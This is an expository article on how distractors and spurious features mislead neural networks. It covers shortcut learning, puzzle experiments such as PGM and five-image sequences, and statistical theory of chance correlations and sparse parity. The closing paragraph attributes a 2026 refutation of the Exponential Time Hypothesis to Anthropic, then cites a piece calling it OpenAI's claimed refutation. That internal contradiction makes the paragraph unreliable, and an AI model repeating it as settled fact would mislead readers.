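# How Distracting Features Impair Learning in Neural Networks

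## What a distracting feature is and how it can mislead a learner

A distracting feature is a part of the input that varies from one example to the next without helping to determine the correct answer. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the examples rarely indicate which parts matter. Training therefore has to make the network rely mostly on the features that determine the answer. Distracting features can slow this process. They can also lead the network to learn a wrong rule that gives right answers until someone tries it on unfamiliar examples.

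### Learning from examples

A *feature* is any property of an example that a learner receives as input, and a *label* is the correct answer for that example. In the papaya example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), colour and softness are features, and the label is whether the fruit is tasty. The *training data* are the labelled examples the learner learns from. *Test data* are labelled examples that developers hold back to measure accuracy on cases the learner has not met. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule linking features to labels, such as "soft papayas are tasty". The *true pattern* is the rule that determines the correct answer, both in training and afterwards. Any hypothesis that differs from it is false, however well it fits the training data.

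A neural network stores its current hypothesis as a large set of numbers, its *weights*, which set how strongly each input raises or lowers the output. Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on some training examples, a formula called the *loss* scores how wrong they are, and a procedure called *gradient descent* changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. It doesn't distinguish a feature that determines the label from one that only accompanies it, because either can lower the loss.

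A common example, discussed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), is a network that has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. The animal's shape determines the label. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the colour of the ground predicts the label in training but does not determine it. This makes ground colour a *spurious feature*. The photographs also differ in whether the animal faces left or right, which is unrelated to its species, so facing direction is a *distractor*. A network that relies on ground colour has learned a *shortcut*. The cows on sand and the camels on grass form the *minority group*, the training examples on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Because these examples are few, a network can misclassify most of them and still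 have high average accuracy, so researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately.

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built an artificial problem with the same kinds of features. Four on-off features, A0, A1, B0 and B1, determine the label, which is "yes" when both A's are on or both B's are on. The researchers then added a coin flip, which is a distractor, and a feature that matches the label 75% of the time, which corresponds to the ground colour.

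A distractor carries no information about the answer, either alone or in combination with other features. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and lights when exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help an observer predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both settles it, so neither switch is a distractor. John and colleagues defined irrelevance to cover such cases. Under their definition, an irrelevant feature adds no information about the answer, whichever other features are already known.

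In statistics, "spurious" describes a link that is not causal and arises from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon's phase causes both, so the link is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is also stable and usable for prediction. Bell and Wang argue that machine-learning researchers tend to ask instead whether a feature is relevant to the task, whether its link with the label holds on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. For a question about learning, relevance and reliability matter most. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the true pattern, so it may stop predicting the label. What counts as relevant depends on the purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,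 and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. If someone wanted to sort the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

### Rejecting a hypothesis by counter-evidence

*Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features* (Zheng, Zha and Wei, 2019), a study of networks that solve visual puzzles, describes how distractors suggest false hypotheses to the learner. To reject these hypotheses and reach the true pattern, the learner needs *counter-evidence*, meaning examples on which a false hypothesis gives the wrong answer. An example with four photographs shows how this works.

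| Photograph | Shape | Ground | Facing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cow | grass | left | cow |
| 2 | camel | sand | right | camel |
| 3 | cow | grass | right | cow |
| 4 | cow | sand | left | cow |

After photographs 1 and 2, three simple hypotheses fit equally well: classify by shape, by ground, or by facing direction, with left for cow and right for camel. Photograph 3 contradicts the facing hypothesis because it shows a cow that faces right, and photograph 4 contradicts the ground hypothesis. Shape still fits all four photographs, but so does a false hypothesis that few people would think of: "cow if on grass or facing left, otherwise camel". It fits because the distractor, facing direction, gives the correct label for the one photograph that the ground rule gets wrong. Ruling it out takes a further photograph, such as a camel on sand facing left, which this hypothesis would label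 a cow.

A learner built on formal logic could work this way, listing every hypothesis and striking out those that an example contradicts. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single set of weights. An example that contradicts the current rule shifts those weights by an amount that depends on the size of the error, so counter-evidence weakens a false hypothesis gradually. A few exceptions among thousands of agreeing examples may barely weaken it, or the network may fit each exception through its accidental details and keep the false rule for everything else.

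When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some hypotheses over others, determines which one it adopts. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this preference as a form of Occam's razor, in which the learner settles on one of the simplest hypotheses available. But the simplest hypothesis can be wrong. For example, a learner may identify camels by the colour of the ground because that is simpler to detect than a camel's outline.

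### Three ways of being misled

A distractor can match the label by chance. Suppose each animal is equally likely to face left or right. The probability that every cow faces left and every camel faces right is one in four for two photographs and about one in a thousand for ten. But if an input has a thousand independent distractors of this kind, on average about one will match all ten labels. The risk is therefore greatest when there are few samples and many distractors. More data is the natural remedy, because each new photograph has an even chance of breaking the accidental pattern. Bell and Wang illustrate this with an apparent link between the moon's phase and air pollution, which a new sample corrects.

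More data removes chance matches only when the hypotheses available to the learner are too restricted to fit each new example separately. John and colleagues illustrate this limit with a medical example. If a patient's social security number is among the features, a rule that looks up the diagnosis by number fits any training set perfectly, since no two patients share a number. Adding patients lengthens the lookup table but produces no evidence against the rule.

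A spurious feature is correlated with the label throughout the data source, unlike a feature that matches the label by chance in a small sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of these correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, where the birds really do spend more time. Others come from how the data was collected, as when one photographer, who signs every picture, supplied all the waterbird images. In either case, collecting more data from the same source reproduces the correlation. If the correlation has no exceptions, no amount of this data can contradict the shortcut. If it has some, a larger collection contains more of them, which may make them harder for the learner to handle one by one, but their share of the data stays the same.

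Test data from the same source do not reveal the fault either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which each kind of object always appears in the same corners and the moons are smaller. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all score well on more pictures of this kind, and only pictures that break the usual arrangement can distinguish between these rules. Training on data in which the spurious link fails often enough to matter corrects the fault. It is harder to explain why training should favour the spurious feature even when the true pattern alone would classify every example correctly, and Nagarajan and colleagues build their theory around this question.

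Many distractors that each match the label only slightly can together do the same kind of harm as one that matches it closely by chance. In any finite sample, facing direction will agree with the label slightly more or slightly less than half the time, so training rarely leaves its weight at exactly zero. One small weight hardly matters, but many can. If a hundred independent distractors each push the output at random by 0.05 towards "cow" or "camel", while shape pushes it by 1 towards the right answer, the random pushes mostly cancel, but their total is still typically about 0.5. In roughly one photograph in fifty, they will outweigh the shape.

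Distractors also lengthen the search. Three features form 3 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950, so a learner looking for a rule that involves two features has far more candidates to consider when most features are irrelevant. It may well find the true pattern, but only after more examples and more computation. More data helps with both problems because it shrinks the stray weights and provides evidence against the extra candidates, but each added distractor may increase the amount of data the learner needs.

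Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules in a way that closely fits the first two kinds of error. A rule that works on the training data but fails on test data from the same source is *overfitting*, which can result from a chance match. A rule that works on both but fails on data from elsewhere is a shortcut. The classification doesn't cover slow learning, which affects how long a network takes to reach a rule but not the rule itself, so someone who looks only at the network's final accuracy can miss it.

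### Two readings of "mean and variance"

Researchers sometimes describe the amount of distraction by its mean and variance, but "amount" can refer to two different things. One is the *distractor count*, the number of distractors in each problem. For example, every puzzle in one set might have exactly two distractors, while in another set half the puzzles have none and half have four. The mean count is 2 in both sets, but the variance is 0 in the first and 4 in the second. It is not obvious in advance which set is worse to learn from, since some puzzles in the second have no distractors. Zheng and colleagues are referring to the count when they write of the "mean number of distracting features". They also vary the "divergence" of these features, which they don't define. The most natural interpretation is the spread of the count.

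The other reading concerns the values a distractor takes. Suppose each photograph is stored with the second of the minute at which it was taken. These values run from 0 to 59, with a mean of about 30 and a variance of about 300. Recording the same moment in milliseconds multiplies the mean by a thousand and the variance by a million, but there is still only one distractor. The change can affect gradient descent. In a simple model that adds up weighted features, the adjustment to a weight at each step is proportional to the feature's value. If the values are ten times larger, the adjustments are too, and the new weight then multiplies a value ten times larger, so the effect on the output grows a hundredfold. A distractor with a large mean and hardly any variance behaves more like a constant. It pushes every prediction the same way and cannot separate cows from camels, though it can make training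 slower or less stable. Practitioners often rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 before training, which removes most of these differences but doesn't change the number of distractors.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use a mathematical model in which the number of distractors and the size of the spurious feature's values can be varied separately. Each example has *d* features. One determines the label, one is spurious and has its values multiplied by a factor *B*, and the remaining *d* − 2 are noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising *d* adds distractors, while raising *B* only enlarges the spurious feature's values.

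The evidence on the two readings differs in kind. Zheng and colleagues change the count directly in experiments on puzzles. Work on values is more often mathematical, and much of it is about spurious features rather than distractors. For example, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the covariance of the data, which measures how much features vary and how much they vary together. A finding about either the count or values is therefore only weak support for a claim about the other.

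### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can prove that a given cause is enough to produce a given failure and show the mechanism step by step, but its conclusions depend on assumptions that are often severe. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh batch of examples at each step. The true pattern in the data is the staircase-lamp rule (XOR), and the data also contain one spurious feature and many random ones. The main theorem requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows, a condition that real datasets may not resemble.

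In a controlled experiment, researchers hold the true pattern and the amount of data fixed, change one thing, such as the number of distractors, and train the network again. If accuracy falls, the change caused the fall, at least for that network and that task. The experiment doesn't show how common such conditions are outside the laboratory. Researchers learn that by observing working systems, where they can find that a hospital's or a company's model relied on a spurious feature. But real datasets differ from one another in many ways, so researchers can rarely tell how much of a failure any one feature explains.

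Trials of remedies show whether a training method improves accuracy, usually on the minority group. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a method can work for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that one popular remedy assumes networks learn spurious features faster than the true pattern, while another assumes networks learn both but give the spurious one too much weight. They write that neither assumption has a theoretical justification so far.

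## Visual puzzle experiments that vary the number of distractors

Adding distractors without changing the true pattern is much easier in computer-generated puzzles than in photographs, because the program that makes the puzzles controls both the rule and everything else that varies. Most of these experiments use the format of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936.

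A Raven matrix is a three-by-three grid of small pictures with the last picture missing. The test-taker chooses the missing picture from a set of options, usually eight. The pictures contain simple shapes and lines, and some regularity connects the pictures in each row or column. For example, the third picture in every row might have a shape only at the positions where the first two pictures both have one. The colours of the shapes and the lines behind them may also vary without any regularity, and nothing in the puzzle indicates which properties matter.

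### How a program builds a puzzle

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a collection of such puzzles with 1.2 million for training and 200,000 for testing. For each puzzle, a program first picks one to four rules at random. A rule combines an object (shapes or lines), an attribute of that object (size, type, colour, position or number) and one of five relations. In a progression, the attribute's values rise along the row or column. AND, OR and XOR are logical operations. In a "consistent union", the three pictures take their values from a common set, in any order. Some combinations make no sense, which leaves 29 possible rules. The program then picks values that obey the chosen rules, fills in the remaining attributes and draws the pictures.

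The remaining attributes can either keep a single value throughout the matrix or vary at random, in which case they are distractors. If the rule concerns the colour of the shapes, for instance, the number and type of the shapes may vary, and so may the colour and type of the lines. Barrett and colleagues did not allow the random values to form a further meaningful relation. A distractor in PGM therefore cannot supply a second complete rule that points to a different answer, so any harm it does is not caused by puzzles having two defensible answers.

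A network can learn to always ignore the direction a cow is facing, but in PGM, colour may be a distractor in one puzzle and follow the rule in the next, so a network that always ignored colour would fail many puzzles. It has to learn to work out from each puzzle's eight pictures which attributes follow a rule. RAVEN, a later collection of 70,000 puzzles, is less demanding in this respect. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), its distracting attributes are orientation and uniformity, so a network could learn to ignore the same two every time.

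Barrett and colleagues' best network compares the pictures in pairs and scores each of the eight options. It chose the right option in 62.6% of test puzzles with distractors and 78.3% of those without, where random guessing would give 12.5%. Its error rate was about 70% higher with distractors. The gap was almost the same on a separate validation set of 20,000 puzzles (63.0% against 79.3%), so it is not specific to one test set. They describe this comparison only briefly and do not say whether they trained the network from scratch on puzzles without distractors. If they only removed distractors from the test, the result would show how a trained network copes with distractors, not how distractors affect its training.

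The comparison also removes all distractors at once rather than varying their number. PGM contains puzzles with different numbers of distractors, but they don't isolate the effect of distractor count because the number of rules changes too. A puzzle with one rule leaves more attributes free to vary than a puzzle with four, yet the network did better on single-rule puzzles than on the others.

Barrett and colleagues also trained a version of the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle's rules as well as choose the answer. With distractors present, this version reached 76.9% accuracy, close to the original network's accuracy without them. That fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in finding out which attributes matter, although the extra training signal might have raised accuracy on puzzles without distractors too. However, misnaming the relations went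 with a larger drop in accuracy (from 86.8% to 32.1%) than misnaming the attributes (from 79.5% to 49.0%). If distractors lowered accuracy only by being mistaken for the attribute that follows the rule, one might expect the larger drop to come with errors about attributes.

### Raising the count, and training on two rules at once

When Zheng and colleagues set the spread of the distractor count to zero, their network's accuracy fell as the mean count rose. They describe the fall as sharp and note that the information about the true pattern had not changed. They show the result in a small chart and give no accuracies in the text, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

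They give exact figures for a smaller experiment with four sets of puzzles, all of which use the AND relation on shapes. The rule concerns the type of shape (circle, triangle and so on) in some sets and the size in others. The attribute outside the rule is either not a distractor or takes random values.

| Training puzzles | Attribute in the rule | Distractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | type | none | 74.2% |
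| Set 2 | size | none | 60.2% |
| Sets 1 and 2 together | type or size | none | 81.0% |
| Set 3 | type | size | 52.5% |
| Set 4 | size | type | 64.5% |
| Sets 3 and 4 together | type or size | the other attribute | 58.2% |

Without distractors, joint training beat separate training on either set, scoring almost 14 points above the 67.2% average of the two separate results. With distractors, this gain disappeared. Joint training scored 58.2%, about the average of the separate results (52.5% and 64.5%). These averages are a fair comparison only if the joint test contained equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle, which the paper does not specify. If joint training used both sets in full, the network also had more puzzles to learn from, which makes the lack of a gain more striking.

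Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain without distractors to each set helping the network represent the attribute it needs for the other. Distractors plausibly remove that gain for a related reason. When the irrelevant attribute never varies, a network can solve both sets by responding to any variation in type or size. When the irrelevant attribute varies at random, the response to size that solves set 4 adds noise in set 3, and the response to type that solves set 3 adds noise in set 4. The network then has to determine which attribute follows the rule in each puzzle, whereas a network trained on set 3 alone can learn to ignore size. The order of the training puzzles also mattered more when distractors were present, and Zheng and colleagues built a training method around that finding.

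In the separate results, going from zero distractors to one had opposite effects on the two rules, an oddity the paper does not discuss. Adding size as a distractor cut accuracy on the type rule by 21.7 points, but adding type as a distractor raised accuracy on the size rule by 4.3 points.

The difference may be partly visual. A small hexagon looks much like a small circle, so random sizes can make types harder to recognise, whereas random types do less to obscure size. On this explanation, random sizes would impair learning by making the relevant attribute harder to recognise, rather than by introducing false hypotheses that the network must rule out. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two mechanisms.

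The small rise may also be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues give one figure per condition and no margin of error, and results on these puzzles can vary a great deal between runs. In *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) repeatedly trained a different network on PGM with identical settings. About half the runs reached roughly 89% accuracy, while the rest reached 98%. Variation of that size could explain a rise of 4.3 points but is less likely to explain a fall of 21.7 points.

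### Whether spread does harm of its own

In their other chart, Zheng and colleagues held the mean number of distractors at one and found that accuracy fell as the "divergence" of the distractors increased. If divergence means the spread of the count, this is surprising, because one might expect the puzzles with no distractors to make up for those with several.

A short calculation shows when they would not. It is an analysis added here and does not come from Zheng and colleagues. Let *A*(*n*) be a network's accuracy on puzzles with *n* distractors, and suppose for now that this curve stays the same whatever mixture of puzzles the network trains on. If the count has mean *m* and variance *v*, then

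average accuracy ≈ *A*(*m*) + ½ *A*″(*m*) × *v*.

The slope of the curve does not appear in the formula because counts above and below the mean cancel out. The formula instead uses *A*″, which measures how the curve bends. *A*″ is negative if each added distractor lowers accuracy more than the one before, and positive if each lowers it less. Since counts are whole numbers, *A*″(1) stands for *A*(0) − 2*A*(1) + *A*(2). The example below uses invented accuracies to compare a set in which every puzzle has one distractor with a set in which half the puzzles have none and half have two, which gives the second set a variance of 1 in distractor count.

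| Accuracy curve | No distractors | One | Two | Average of the mixed set | Effect of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | none |
| Bends downward | 80% | 75% | 60% | 70% | 5 points lower |
| Flattens out | 80% | 65% | 60% | 70% | 5 points higher |

Spread alone therefore lowers average accuracy only where the curve bends downward. The curve must eventually flatten, because accuracy has a floor at the level of guessing. This floor also limits the loss of accuracy at large spreads, where the approximation is no longer reliable. For example, if five puzzles in six have no distractors and the sixth has six, the mean stays at one but the variance rises to 5. A network that solves 80% of the puzzles without distractors and guesses on those with distractors still averages about 69%.

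Some evidence suggests that such curves can bend downward at low counts. *BoardgameQA* (2023), a test of reasoning about facts and rules in written English, comes in versions with zero, one or two distracting facts at each step. Language models trained on the task lost little accuracy at the middle level and much more at the highest. *BoardgameQA* suggests that a few distractors may help by keeping a model from learning spurious correlations, which could also be why random types did not hurt performance on Zheng and colleagues' size rule. But reasoning about written rules is very different from solving visual matrices, so the shape of the curve in one task is weak evidence about its shape in the other.

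The assumption that the curve stays fixed may well be wrong, because changing how much the number of distractors varies across training puzzles also changes what the network learns from. A puzzle with no distractors provides no evidence about which attributes to ignore, because its irrelevant attributes never vary. Varying the number more widely also tends to increase the variety of distractors. If every puzzle has exactly one, it can be the same attribute each time, whereas a puzzle with two needs two different attributes. The joint-training experiment suggests that this variety is harmful when an attribute is a distractor in some puzzles but follows the rule in others. A wider spread could then reduce accuracy at every number of distractors, even if the curve were straight.

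Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each trained network on puzzles with zero, one and two distractors and reporting each accuracy. If a network trained on a mixture of zero and two distractors scored 75% on puzzles with zero and 55% on puzzles with two, while a network trained on exactly one scored 80% and 60% on the same puzzles, the change in training would account for the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues do not report these accuracies. Their chart for a spread of zero plots accuracy against the number of distractors, but they probably trained a new network for each mean, in which case the chart does not show how any one network performs across counts.

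"Divergence" could instead refer to the values the distractors take. Zheng and colleagues' released code may not settle the question, since its notes list the part for PGM as still to be done. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) provides some evidence on the effect of varied values. It added random noise to the colours and sizes of objects while keeping each object within its category, so that a red object still looked red. With this noise, four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, matched scenes by the relations between objects less often, and larger noise had a larger effect. The models had already been trained, so the result concerns how they use what they have learned and does not show that variance in the values slows learning.

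### Networks that learn from five images

In PGM, a network learns from over a million puzzles, and the generator prevents distractors from forming accidental rules. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) instead studied networks that start each problem with random weights and learn only from that problem's images. Nothing in their setup prevents a distractor from following a pattern by chance.

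Each problem shows a sequence of five images, and the task is to pick the sixth from four options. All the shapes within an image are identical. One feature, which may be their number, size or shade of grey, rises steadily along the sequence. Each of the other four features either stays constant or acts as a distractor, taking a new random value in every image, so a problem has zero to four distractors. The incorrect options break the steady rise. Distractors take random values in all four options, so they don't help identify the correct one.

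The network outputs a single number for each image. Ten steps of training adjust the weights to make this number change by the same amount from each image to the next. The network then picks the option that best continues the sequence. It trains without labels for the relevant feature or the correct answer to any problem.

Barak and Loewenstein ran 500 problems for each of the 16 ways of choosing the distractors, and repeated this for each of the three features that can follow the rule. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 25% for guessing. It was 70% when the rule applied to shade, 53% for size and 50% for number. Accuracy was close to perfect in some cases with no distractors, and it fell as more were added. Since no feature averaged more than 70% across the 16 conditions, the average for at least one feature must have been close to 30 points below its accuracy without distractors.

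The researchers traced the mechanism through the network's layers. The early layers, with their random weights, respond to many properties of the images, and some of these responses happen to rise or fall along the sequence. Training changes the weights that carry those responses the most, so it amplifies any feature that follows the order of the images, whether or not that feature is part of the true pattern. As training went on, the output became more strongly correlated with the relevant feature and, to a lesser degree, with the irrelevant ones. In the six conditions where one of the three features followed the rule and another was the only distractor, accuracy tended to be higher when the output tracked the relevant feature more closely than the distractor. The sample is small, but another test supports the same account. When the relevant feature alternated between two values instead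 of rising, accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing.

Distractors can therefore mislead these networks when their values happen to follow the image order. Five distinct values can appear in 120 orders, of which one rises steadily and one falls steadily, so the chance of a steady trend is 2/120, or 1/60. With four independent distractors, the chance that at least one has such a trend is 1 − (59/60)⁴, or about 6.5%.

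The real problems differ from this ideal. Shape and arrangement have no natural order. Size and shade have only six possible values each, so values often repeat. The chance of a trend is about 0.15% if values must rise with every image or fall with every image, and 6.4% if neighbouring images may have equal values.

Perfect trends are too rare to account for most of the damage. Even if each one reduced a flawless network to guessing, a rate of 6.5% would lower accuracy by only about 5 points. Partial trends are much more common. Of the 120 orders, 10 form a steady rise or fall after at most one swap of neighbouring values, and at least one of four distractors has such an order 29% of the time. The correlation between five random values and their position in the sequence is typically around 0.5 or −0.5. The networks amplify features in proportion to how strongly they follow the order, so almost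 every distractor receives some of the amplification meant for the relevant feature. There is also little evidence against a false trend, because five images provide only four steps that could contradict it.

Barak and Loewenstein also let some networks keep their weights from one problem to the next. Practice on 1,000 problems without distractors, all with the same relevant feature, raised average accuracy on that feature from 58% to 74% but lowered accuracy on the others. They then trained networks on size and number problems together. The networks did not improve on both when whichever of the two features was irrelevant varied between practice problems and acted as a distractor in the tests. They did improve on both when that feature had the same fixed value throughout and the two kinds of problem alternated in short blocks. Fixing the value also made the tests easier, so the comparison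 does not fully isolate the effect of practice. Still, the result agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found with a different network and kind of puzzle. Training on two rules together can improve performance on both until the feature that matters for one becomes a distractor for the other.

### How much depends on the network

Later work on PGM shows that how much distractors reduce accuracy depends heavily on the network and how it is trained. Jahrens and Martinetz used Barrett and colleagues' network and kept the distractors, but to prevent overfitting they replaced dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 82.3%, a larger gain than the 15.7 points Barrett and colleagues obtained by removing the distractors. Penalising weights might help against distractors in particular because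 it shrinks stray weights that do little to lower the training loss, but Jahrens and Martinetz did not test that explanation.

Jahrens and Martinetz then added more layers for comparing pictures, a new way of encoding brightness and a different version of gradient descent, and reached 98.0% accuracy. Removing the distractors could therefore add no more than 2 percentage points. But final accuracy does not measure how quickly a network learns. The training took about 240 passes through 1.2 million puzzles, and they did not measure how much less training a network would need without distractors.

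A network's structure can matter as much as its training. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) describes puzzles in which a network judges whether two shapes are the same while irrelevant colours appear in other images of the sequence. As the researchers withheld more of the shapes from training, two kinds of network became less accurate on unfamiliar shapes, but a third stayed close to perfect. This third kind receives only a table of how similar each image is to every other. The colours always appear at the same positions in the sequence, so the network can learn to ignore their entries in the table.

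High accuracy on PGM does not show that a network has learned the true pattern, either. In one version of the dataset, the training puzzles use only the lower half of the range of colours or sizes and the test puzzles use the upper half, but the relations are the same. Barrett and colleagues' network scored 17.2% on this version and Jahrens and Martinetz's scored 14.9%, both close to guessing. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) still describes the gap between fitting familiar puzzles and generalising to new ones as a central problem of the field.

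Some of the accuracy may come from the answer options. Barrett and colleagues trained a network on the eight options alone, without the matrix, and it scored 22.4%, about 10 points above guessing. The flaw was more serious in RAVEN, where a network given only the options came close to the best results of its time, according to Say Eren and colleagues. RAVEN's options contained a spurious feature that let a network succeed without separating the relevant attributes from the distractors.

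One reviewer of Zheng and colleagues' paper objected mainly that the task was artificial. Artificiality is partly an advantage for measuring the effect of distractors, because a PGM distractor is random by design and an experimenter can switch it off. In photographs, the background, lighting and pose vary together, and some of them predict the label. The puzzle experiments give strong evidence that pure distractors can lower accuracy in small networks, but the size of that loss does not generalize to photographs, where distractors and spurious features occur together, or to the much larger networks now in use.

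## Statistical theory of chance patterns and irrelevant inputs

The program that generates PGM puzzles keeps distractors from forming accidental rules, while a network that learns from five images constantly encounters accidental trends. Most real datasets lie between these cases. Nothing prevents accidental patterns in them, but they contain far more than five examples. Probability theory predicts how many such patterns to expect and how many more examples a learner needs as the number of distractors grows. The number of extra examples depends heavily on the learner.

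### Chance matches and chance correlations

A thousand coin-flip distractors produce about one perfect match with ten labels, as in the example of the direction the animals face. In general, *p* such distractors produce *p*/2ⁿ perfect matches with *n* labels on average, so 1,000 distractors produce about 0.001 with 20 labels. Keeping the risk of any perfect match below 1% takes 17 labels for 1,000 distractors, and one more each time the number of distractors doubles.

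Partial matches fade much more slowly as examples are added. With *n* examples, the correlation between a distractor and the labels is typically about 1/√*n*, and the largest among *p* distractors is about √(2 ln *p* / *n*). For 1,000 distractors and 100 examples, this formula gives 0.37, slightly above the true average of about 0.34. Halving the largest chance correlation takes four times as many examples. The number of distractors matters less, since going from a thousand to a million only raises the estimate from 0.37 to 0.53, and doubling the examples brings it back to 0.37.

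Weak chance correlations can also add up, as the statistician David Freedman showed in *A note on screening regression equations* (1983). He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and used linear regression to predict one column from a weighted sum of the other 50. He then kept only the columns that seemed to matter and fitted the regression again to the same rows.

Freedman did this ten times, and *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it with 1,000 random tables. On average, the first regression explained 50% of the variation in the answer, although no column carried any information about it. Each column explains about 1/100 of the variation by chance, so 50 columns explain about half. The standard F-test allows for this. Its statistic is about 1 when the columns are pure noise, and it averaged 1.05 here.

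The second regression appeared to show a relationship where none existed. Alexej kept the columns that passed a lenient significance threshold of 25%, which about 12 or 13 of the 50 would pass by luck. The explained variation fell to 31%, but the F statistic rose to 3.28. The average p-value, the probability of a fit at least this good if no relationship existed, fell from 0.50 to 0.011. This p-value is misleading because the test is valid only for columns chosen before seeing the data.

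Selection also distorts estimates of real effects. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, generated tables of 40 rows with seven distractors and one weak true feature, whose weight was 0.05. When a common selection procedure kept the true feature, its estimated weight averaged 0.168, because the procedure tended to keep it only in samples that exaggerated its effect. Averaging the estimates from all possible regressions, weighted by how well the data supported each regression, gave 0.031.

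Training a neural network uses the same examples to choose which features to rely on and to measure how well they fit. High training accuracy can therefore mislead in a similar way, even though the network doesn't discard columns and start again. Testing on new data exposes the error, because Freedman's noise columns would predict nothing in new rows.

### Data needed and search needed

A learner needs enough data to tell the true pattern from every false hypothesis, and it also has to find the true pattern among them. Distractors increase the number of candidates to search much more than the minimum amount of data needed. Suppose the label depends on 3 on-off inputs, combined in a known way, and the learner has to find out which 3. Going from 20 inputs to 100 raises the number of candidates from 1,140 to 161,700, a factor of 142. The information needed to single out one candidate is the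 base-2 logarithm of their number, which rises only from about 10 bits to 17. A label supplies at most one bit, so the minimum number of examples rises by about seven.

The halving algorithm, which Littlestone (1988) analyses in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, comes close to this minimum when measured in mistakes. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and predicts what most of them predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes with 20 inputs and 17 with 100. But it must evaluate every hypothesis on the list, so its computation grows with the number of hypotheses rather than with the logarithm of that number.

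*Sparse parity* is the standard example of a rule that takes a great deal of search to find, even when a small amount of data is enough to determine it. It extends the staircase lamp example to *k* relevant switches hidden among *d*. The label depends on whether an odd or even number of the relevant switches are up, and the other *d* − *k* switches are distractors. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that about *k* log *d* examples contain enough information to identify the relevant switches.

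The search is hard because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Suppose the true pattern uses inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a learner tries 1, 2 and 4. This guess gives the right label exactly when inputs 3 and 4 agree, which happens half the time. A guess with all three inputs wrong is also right half the time. Many examples contradict each guess, but their accuracy does not show that the first has two of the three inputs right.

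This difficulty has been proved for learners that work with averages. In the *statistical query* model, a learner chooses a quantity, such as the agreement between a guess and the label, and receives its average over the data, accurate to within a small error called the tolerance. The learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because each step averages the adjustments computed from many examples.

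*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains why such queries reveal so little. One query can correlate noticeably with at most 1/τ² possible parities, where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, each query can test at most 100 candidates, so a learner that must be sure of finding the right one needs at least about 11 queries for 1,140 candidates and about 1,600 for 161,700. More data shrinks the tolerance, so each query can test more candidates and a learner with more examples can use fewer queries.

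In general, the number of queries needed at a fixed tolerance grows in proportion to *d*ᵏ. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) states that the corresponding number of examples is proportional to *d*ᵏ⁻¹. For a rule on three inputs (*k* = 3), increasing the total number of inputs *d* from 20 to 100 multiplies the number of examples by 25, while the information needed rises by only 70%.

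These lower bounds come from counting queries and don't assume that any other problem is hard, so they still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm. Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis are no longer supported by it, as Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

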